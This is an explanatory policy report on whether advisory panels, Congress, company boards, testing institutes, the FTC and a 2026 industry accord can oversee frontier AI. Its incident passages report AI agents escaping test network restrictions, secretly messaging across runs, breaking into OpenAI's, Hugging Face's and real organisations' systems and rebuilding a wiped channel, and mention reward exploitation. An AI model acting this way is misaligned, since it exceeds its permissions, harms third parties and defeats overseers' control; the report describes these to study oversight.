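# Can existing committees in government and industry oversee frontier AI? Advisory panels, legislatures, company boards and think tanks

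## Which committees exist and what overseeing frontier AI would require

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Governments, legislatures and these companies have many committees with some responsibility for it, and research organisations outside government advise all of them. A body can oversee a developer if it can learn what the developer is doing, judge it, and make the developer change or stop. Many committees can do one or two of these things. What each can do depends mainly on its legal powers.

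### The bodies and their powers

Advisory panels are groups of experts that a government or company appoints to give advice it need not follow. They normally have no legal power beyond making recommendations. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), an overview written for Congress, the US federal government reported 1,021 such panels in the 2023 fiscal year, including 264 at the Department of Health and Human Services. One of them, PCAST, advises the president on science and technology.

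Legislative committees are groups of elected members who hold hearings, question witnesses and prepare bills. In the US Congress they divide the work by subject, so AI falls to several of them. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists, for instance, a House Judiciary subcommittee for courts, intellectual property, AI and the internet. House and Senate rules let committees issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2015). If a witness refuses, the Congressional Research Service counts three formal remedies: Congress can punish the witness itself, refer the case for criminal prosecution, or ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* explains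 that witnesses keep their constitutional protections, including the Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, and that the president can claim executive privilege over White House deliberations. A committee cannot order a company to withdraw a model, because that requires a law, which both chambers must pass and the president must usually sign.

A board committee is a group of a company's directors with a particular duty, such as overseeing safety. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and can instruct management, so a committee can hold direct power over a model if the full board has delegated it.

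Public testing institutes are government bodies that examine AI models and report what they find. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) lists institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Japan, as well as France's INESIA and the European Union's AI Office. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called CAISSI. The AI Office also helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

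Think tanks are research organisations outside government that try to inform or change policy. They have no legal powers, but they publish research, brief officials and testify when a committee invites them.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Most federal advisory panels in the United States work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress objected that the panels of the time had multiplied without a common policy and worked out of public view. Stuessy and Marchsteiner quote a concern from a 1972 Senate report that, without public scrutiny, "subjective influence not in the public interest" could reach federal decision-makers.

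Under the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), no panel may meet until it has filed a charter that states its objectives, its duties, its cost and the official to whom it reports. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, and neither the appointing authority nor any special interest may inappropriately influence its advice. But the Act does not specify how to measure balance, and agency heads normally choose the members.

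Meetings are open to the public by default. The agency announces them in advance in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and anyone may file a statement. Anyone may also inspect minutes, working papers and drafts, unless freedom-of-information law exempts them. The president or agency head can close part of a meeting but must give reasons in writing. A federal official must approve and attend every meeting, and can adjourn it. The panel expires after two years unless the president or the official who created it renews it, though Congress can set a different term for panels it creates.

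The National Commission on Forensic Science, which had advised the Justice Department since 2013, expired in April 2017 after a change of administration. Presidents have also made broader cuts by executive order, telling agencies in both 1993 and 2019 to abolish a third of the advisory panels they had set up at their own discretion.

The Act also exempts panels that advise the Central Intelligence Agency and groups made up wholly of federal employees, and its implementing rule exempts subcommittees that report only to a parent panel. Any of these groups could lawfully discuss a sensitive AI model without leaving a public record.

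Advice under the Act is not binding. Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, panels serve "solely for advisory functions", and only the president or a federal officer may decide what to do about their recommendations. This makes sense because panel members are unelected, they often serve part-time, and some work for the firms that a decision would affect. The Act comes closest to requiring the government to consider advice when a panel advises the president. Within a year of such a panel's public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what action will follow, or why none will.

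### Five requirements

According to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Say No?*, an AI overseer needs information, authority, independence and time. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds expertise. Together these make five requirements: information, expertise, authority, independence and speed.

An overseer needs information first, because most of it starts out inside the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates upstream information, about how a developer built and tested a model, from downstream information, such as operating logs and user complaints. Developers have sometimes withheld or limited upstream information. Without it, an overseer can judge only what the company chooses to show and may not know what else to ask.

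A committee needs expertise to interpret the information it receives. Without it, a committee could have every test result for a new model and still be unable to tell a worrying result from a harmless one. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study comparing possible oversight bodies, argues that such a body needs a standing technical staff as well as knowledgeable members, because members who meet a few times a year cannot do the analysis themselves.

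Authority is the power to make the developer act on the judgement, and it comes in degrees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes placing outside assessors within companies, asks developers to publish their planned responses to findings. A duty to respond has some value even when nobody can order the developer to act. But a body with no authority at all can identify a danger correctly and still change nothing. Authority can also fail when it isn't used. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

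Independence matters because an overseer can have the other four and still not want to use them. Regulatory capture happens when a rule-maker or adviser starts to favour the interests of the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery. An overseer may rely on a company for access, technical staff or its members' next jobs, and come to see matters as the company does. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing an outside supervisor by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They cite the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron while signing its accounts, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people after the US regulator had allowed Boeing to check its own work. Both cases show that a formal check can be in place and not work, though neither proves that dependence alone caused the failure.

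A committee that meets every other requirement must still act quickly, because even a correct order can't prevent harm that has already happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They concede that the comparison has no natural threshold. A slow check of a quickly built model becomes dangerous when the company starts on the next model before questions about the last one are resolved.

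The requirements can conflict. People who understand frontier models often work, or have worked, for the companies that build them, so choosing members for their expertise can make a committee less independent. Open meetings discourage capture, but companies are unlikely to disclose trade secrets in them. But no single committee has to meet all five requirements. A testing institute could find a fault and a regulator could act on it, as long as the regulator receives the finding in time.

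### One model from training to incident

When a US company plans a model more capable than its last, its executives and senior researchers know about the decision to train it, and the board very likely does too, given the cost. In a sense the company may have decided much earlier, because a company that has signed large computing contracts will want to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead.

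Researchers can object to the training run, and resign if nobody listens. The chief executive or the board can forbid it. No federal official can forbid it under a general AI law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) found that as of August 2026 the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute and relied on executive policy, existing agency powers and state laws for particular uses. A congressional committee could subpoena the company's plans if it knew about them.

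Next, the company uses the model internally to write code or run experiments, perhaps for months before a customer sees it. Stix and colleagues call this internal deployment and quote the International AI Safety Report's remark that "very little is publicly known" about it. Employees know about it and may object, but outside testers can object only if the company has granted them access. Management and the board keep the power to forbid it.

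It is disputed whether the law covers internal use at all. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that rules which take effect on "deployment", or when a company places a system on the market, may miss it. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the EU, some of them only proposals, and concluded that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public release. The two findings are compatible, because a company can act on the narrow reading until a regulator or court adopts the wider one.

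After public release, customers, journalists, think tanks and rival companies can try the model, and legislators can call hearings about it, so it becomes easy to object. In the United States, the company still holds the general power to forbid, while agencies and states can enforce existing law against particular uses or harms. Six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the pact is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) said it leaves the companies to police themselves. In the EU, the AI Act requires documentation from providers of general-purpose models and more from those whose models pose systemic risks, which gives a public authority a legal basis for stepping in.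 By the time a model is released, though, much has happened that is hard to reverse. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

A case at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how long it can take to understand an incident well enough to respond. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) got past network restrictions during the company's internal training and security tests. They passed messages between test runs that should have been separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on an account by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in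 May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July. It took them about two months even though they had the best access and the most expertise.

Outside bodies responded later still. *Artificial Intelligence*, a list kept by the House Science Committee Republicans, records that the committee's chairman made a statement on 15 September after a briefing on an "AI Agent Cyber Incident", very probably this one. The UN panel published its account on 21 September.

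OpenAI had full authority over its own test systems, but its first fix did not last. It rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish institutional control, which is the right to order a stop, from technical control, which is the ability to make that order work. A committee cannot create technical control by voting for it.

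After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. A developer can therefore hold evidence of an incident without knowing it. In that case, a subpoena or board inquiry would not reveal the incident until someone searched the records.

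### How to tell whether advice had influence

A panel with no power to forbid anything may still matter if the people who have that power listen to it. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, therefore treats the levers an actor holds separately from the pathways by which others influence their use. Influence is the difference between the decision officials make with advice and the one they would have made without it. Nobody can observe the second decision, so influence has to be inferred.

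Researchers usually start by comparing a panel's recommendations with what the government later did. Astrachan and colleagues cite an advisory board on the FBI's criminal-justice databases, which reported for the 2025 fiscal year that the bureau had adopted 96% of its recommendations. They admit that the reasons are not entirely clear, but suggest that the board has unusual leverage because police forces that ignore the resulting standards lose access to the databases. That explains why police forces comply better than it explains why the FBI adopts the recommendations. Almost all of the board's members work in law enforcement, so they may simply want the same things as the FBI.

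A panel and an agency can also agree for other reasons. Officials may have already decided what to do and appointed a panel likely to agree; some academics cited by Astrachan and colleagues think agencies' political leaders use panels mainly to counter the views of career staff. A scandal may also have pushed the panel and agency towards the same answer. Panels claim less influence than one might expect from the 96%. In federal survey data for 2025, only 38% of them reported contributing to major policy changes, though this figure is self-assessed and could be too high or too low.

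Timing can rule out a panel's influence, since advice cannot have caused a decision that officials had already made. Drafting records are better evidence. If a provision is missing from a rule's early drafts and then appears in the panel's own wording soon after the panel reports, coincidence is unlikely. The open-records provisions of the 1972 Act therefore help researchers, although they cover the panel's papers and not all of the agency's.

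Participants can describe what the documents leave out, but people tend to remember their own work as important. Former participants in the forensic science commission told the Stanford researchers that its influence came from a clear charter, technical subcommittees and closeness to the Justice Department's leadership. The record gives their account some support, because the department endorsed several of the commission's proposals and directed laboratories to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" in reports and testimony. The evidence would be stronger if officials had opposed a change on record before the commission recommended it.

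Counting matches can also understate a panel's influence. If a panel persuades officials to drop a bad idea before they announce it, there is no decision to match, and perhaps no record outside the minutes.

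## The view that companies can oversee themselves

President Trump thinks the companies that build frontier AI should oversee it, as does David Sacks, his former AI czar, who still advises him. This view became US policy on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is only Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

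### The case for self-regulation

The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks also said that companies are responsible for the safety of their own technology, and he called public fear of AI "a panic".

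The best argument for this arrangement is that developers know their models better than anyone else. They hold the training records and logs, employ the people who can read them, and can halt a training run immediately. An outside inspector would probably have taken longer than the two months that OpenAI's own engineers needed to understand what their agents were doing. Companies also sometimes stop voluntarily. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

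But a company can know about a danger and still not act on it. Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had the information and authority to act, and its executives chose not to.

Another reason to avoid legislation is that AI develops quickly, so a rule written for one generation of models may not suit the next. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The Accord shows how fast an industry can move when it wants to. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the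 Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. The final text covers models that hack other systems, a problem that three of the signatories had disclosed only that summer.

Congress could not have passed a law in that time. But companies can agree quickly on promises that no court will enforce. A law could also set a general duty and let an agency update the details, so this argument is stronger against detailed statutes than against legislation in general.

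Trump's own argument is largely about competition with China. On the morning of the signing, he said "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" of this importance, and he described a race with no "second place". IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reports that, when asked whether China might overtake the United States, he said it could happen only if "we're stupid and we force these people into other countries". He was talking about where companies build data centres, which depends on electricity and local opposition as well as regulation, so the remark doesn't show that a safety law would drive developers abroad. Trump also said that the United States was "leading by a lot", and a country with a long lead has more time for checks. His supporters could answer that the lead might not last.

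The companies also make a commercial argument. Zuckerberg said that the Accord should give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended, and Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Customers leave products they distrust, so developers have good reason to fix faults that their customers notice. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. For example, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during testing, which harmed Hugging Face as a third party rather than as a customer of the model.

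Sacks's answer to that objection is product liability, which lets people injured by a product sue its maker. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers this to government approval of models. He also told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they wanted to slow down, they should do so without asking for anything in return. Liability doesn't require officials to understand a model before its release, and it makes carelessness expensive. But it applies only after harm has occurred, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company can pay. It also relies on courts, so Sacks's position is not pure self-regulation.

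Some of the signatories claimed less for the Accord than the administration did. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the pact was only "a start" and that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg, the Accord's main author, also called it a start. Amodei proposed federal legislation in November.

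### The four layers of the Accord

The Accord calls for each company to set up four layers of controls and audits. In the first layer, the company monitors "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". Alignment means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also keep its models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Because this layer starts with training, it covers dangers that a check at release would miss. But the Accord does not define what makes controls "robust", and it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Rugaber and colleagues note that some signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

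The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure any problems get fixed. Banks have long used internal auditors this way because the people who run a control may not notice, or admit, that it has failed. The team can see nearly everything, but its members work for the company they are checking. The reported warnings at OpenAI suggest that such a team can do little if executives disagree with it.

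An outside auditor or evaluator provides the third layer. Like the internal team, it assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. A company could design weak controls, run them as designed and pass. The Accord also leaves the company to find its own auditor, and presumably to pay for it, much as Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen.

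The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. This is the only layer whose members could outrank the chief executive, though the Accord does not expressly give them power to stop a model. A later section examines the record at several companies of whether directors use such power.

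The design is sensible in principle. Each layer checks the one before it, and bad news can reach the board without going through the chief executive. Its main weakness is that every reporting route ends inside the company. The Accord does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promises. It also sets no deadlines, so a company that has not yet hired an auditor has not broken it. Stan notes that it sets no penalties either.

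The Accord also doesn't name an enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". He also said the companies are "really gonna be policing each other". But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, not to inspect one another or act against a company that falls short. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

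### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump announced an official task force to follow up the Accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

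The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That gave it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from PCAST, the president's science advisers.

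The reporting system could supply some of the information that stays inside companies under the Accord. The first case before the Force's leaders involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but they did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them. According to the White House, participants in the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. No statute created the Force, so any legal power it uses must come from its members' own agencies, such as Ferguson's power at the Federal Trade Commission to investigate companies.

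The public may also find it hard to follow the Force's work. Its named members are all federal officials, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on open meetings and minutes probably don't apply. A company could then report an incident to the government without the public learning of it. That might encourage companies to report, but outsiders would have to rely on the Force to judge whether the response was adequate.

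### Brokers and nuclear operators

The Accord's regular meetings could grow into a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicted this in October in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expected Clayton to give the six companies "an implicit green light". The administration has not announced such a plan, but Clayton knows the model well, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the best-known American example.

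The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is an example of industry self-regulation. It writes and enforces rules for US brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish brokers itself. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine a member, bar an individual from the industry or expel a firm, which usually ends the firm's brokerage business.

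FINRA's powers depend on that government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body that could shut down a developer would very probably also need a statute and an agency to review its decisions. Even with both, it could miss a great deal. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar investment fraud.

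The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a more encouraging example of an industry overseeing its own safety. US utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and no law requires them to obey it. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them among the companies' chief executives, who don't want to come last in front of their peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

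Still, INPO has a government regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every plant, keeps its own inspectors there and can order a shutdown. Rees describes how INPO criticised Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the closure, INPO told the owner's directors that management was at fault, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

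Frontier AI has no close equivalent to either arrangement in the United States. A developer needs no federal licence to train or release a model, so a self-regulatory body could not revoke one or ask an agency to. Membership is also voluntary. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign the Accord, with no apparent penalty. A signatory that left would risk embarrassment and perhaps the loss of the administration's goodwill.

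AI developers share one of the nuclear industry's motives, since a disaster at one company could lead to strict laws for the rest. But the utilities of 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could teach one another about safety without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. A company that pauses to fix a problem may fall behind one that doesn't, and sharing a safety finding may reveal how a new model works.

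In place of a licence, the government could refuse contracts to developers that break the body's rules. Nvidia, which sells AI chips to much of the industry and signed the Accord, could in theory also refuse to supply those developers. Nobody has committed to either step, and a joint refusal to supply a competitor might break competition law.

Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supports an industry body but doubts that it would work if the six companies ran it alone. He writes that "no one will trust the six AI companies" to define safety and judge themselves by their own definition. He expects them to concentrate on whether AI can improve itself, on cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and on whether developers can control their models. Child safety and leaks of personal information might then get less attention. He proposes letting a national laboratory help decide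 what to measure, and admitting hospitals, banks and public-interest groups as a second class of members. These members could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice. The public-interest directors on FINRA's board are a similar safeguard. But an appeal would achieve little unless the overseer could overrule the companies, and Nguyen leaves it to the Force to assess whether the government needs further legal powers.

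### A capability limit measured by perplexity

Neither the Accord nor its regular meetings would limit how capable a model may become. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on such limits (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Developers would set a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, pass it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and then set the next one. Altman and Brockman said that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than give up human control.

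Such an agreement needs a measure that every developer can apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

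Perplexity is attractive because it is easy to calculate and usually falls steadily as developers train larger models on more data. A fall could be an early sign of a more capable model, before anyone had worked out everything the model could do. To compare models fairly, all the developers would need to use the same text, which none of their models had seen in training, and correct for differences in how the models divide words.

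Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, such as a program that passes its tests, instead of for predicting text. This training can make a model much better at writing software while hardly changing its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a far more capable model. Reinforcement learning can also teach models to exploit flaws in the scoring.

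Human ability is also an awkward reference point for this measure. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, although those models were much worse than people at most intellectual work. The developers would have to base each limit on other evidence of danger, such as tests of a model's ability to hack or do AI research, and it might then be better to define the limits by those test results directly.

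Even with a better measure, someone would have to decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If each company decides for itself, the one that most wants to continue will be judging its own safeguards. Competitors gain from every delay, so they may withhold approval out of self-interest. FINRA's members can appeal such disputes to the SEC, but the AI companies have not agreed on anyone to hear appeals.

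## The view that existing public bodies already have the powers they need

Courts and government agencies can already overrule AI companies on many matters, whether or not a company has signed the Accord. Some people conclude that Congress need not create an AI regulator, because laws on consumer protection, defective products, securities, exports and national emergencies already apply to developers. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) argued for starting with "vigorously enforcing the laws on the books". Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank that made the same case to federal agencies in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Starting with existing laws leaves room for new ones later. The approach has practical appeal because agencies already have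 investigators, lawyers and decades of court rulings to rely on, while a new statute could take years.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, examines whether the US government could use its existing powers to track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. Its short answer is "no" for a complete system of this kind, but it identifies several laws that could support part of one. The government has since used two of those laws against AI developers.

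### Export controls

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It usually publishes a list of items that need a licence. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for particular exports because of the risk that they will serve a prohibited purpose, such as foreign military intelligence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about chip sales to China and Russia.

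On 12 June 2026 the department sent such a letter to Anthropic about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

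So an existing agency did take a frontier model off the market, and it could act quickly partly because nobody else had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). No other agency therefore checked whether Commerce had judged the danger correctly.

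The order's legal basis is doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the department can require a licence only for an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its code. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown points to a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now.

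The essay notes that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it. This counts against an argument the department could make, that access to Fable is equivalent to release because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. The order also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but it covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether they were lawful.

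Even a lawful order would have limits. Export rules generally exempt software that anyone can download, so they offer little control over a model once its developer has published the weights. They also don't stop a company from training a model or letting its American staff use it.

### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, could give the government more power over a company. Section 705 lets the president demand information needed for national defence, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on the training of powerful models and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Another part of the Act lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory, a president could use it to reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met safety conditions. The Institute for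 Law & AI thought this unlikely, since no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Congress must also keep renewing the Act, and its 2019 renewal lasted only until September 2025.

If the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets them investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or nationals. A president might, for example, require a US developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it doesn't cover purely domestic sales.

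### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Because both definitions include the word "likely", the FTC doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt.

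The FTC has already used this general ban to regulate a technical field. It argued in a series of cases that companies treated customers unfairly by protecting personal data carelessly. Most of the companies settled and agreed to adopt particular security practices and submit to outside audits. Several also had to delete models built with illegally collected data. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the FTC could seek similar settlements with AI developers. These audits would be more binding than those in the Accord, because a company that breaks an FTC order faces financial penalties.

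The FTC can also compel companies to hand over information, even when it doesn't suspect wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their AI partnerships. Its staff published their report a year later, which is quick for a study of this kind but slow compared with the release of new models.

The FTC began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and the inquiry became public the day after the companies signed the Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October it sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it has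 sent similar demands to people at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

These demands could give the government much of the information that the Accord lets companies withhold, but what the FTC could do with it is less clear. The incidents that prompted the inquiry mostly involved unreleased models that broke into other organisations' systems, and the FTC would have to show that consumers were misled or likely to be harmed. It might be able to show this if, for example, a company had advertised its testing as secure. For dangers such as help with weapons, the Institute for Law & AI cites commentators who call the ban on unfair practices an "awkward tool".

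The FTC's independence is also in question. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic has warned investors that it expects to keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny. OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena, so the inquiry is not aimed at Anthropic alone. Still, a law this broad leaves officials a lot of choice about whom to pursue.

Anthropic gave that warning in the papers for its share offering, so securities law applies. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose the risks that matter to investors, and shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue if its disclosures are misleading. This makes it expensive to lie about a danger. But a company can describe a danger accurately in its prospectus and then carry on as before.

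### State lawsuits and product liability

States have gone further than the FTC and taken OpenAI to court. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

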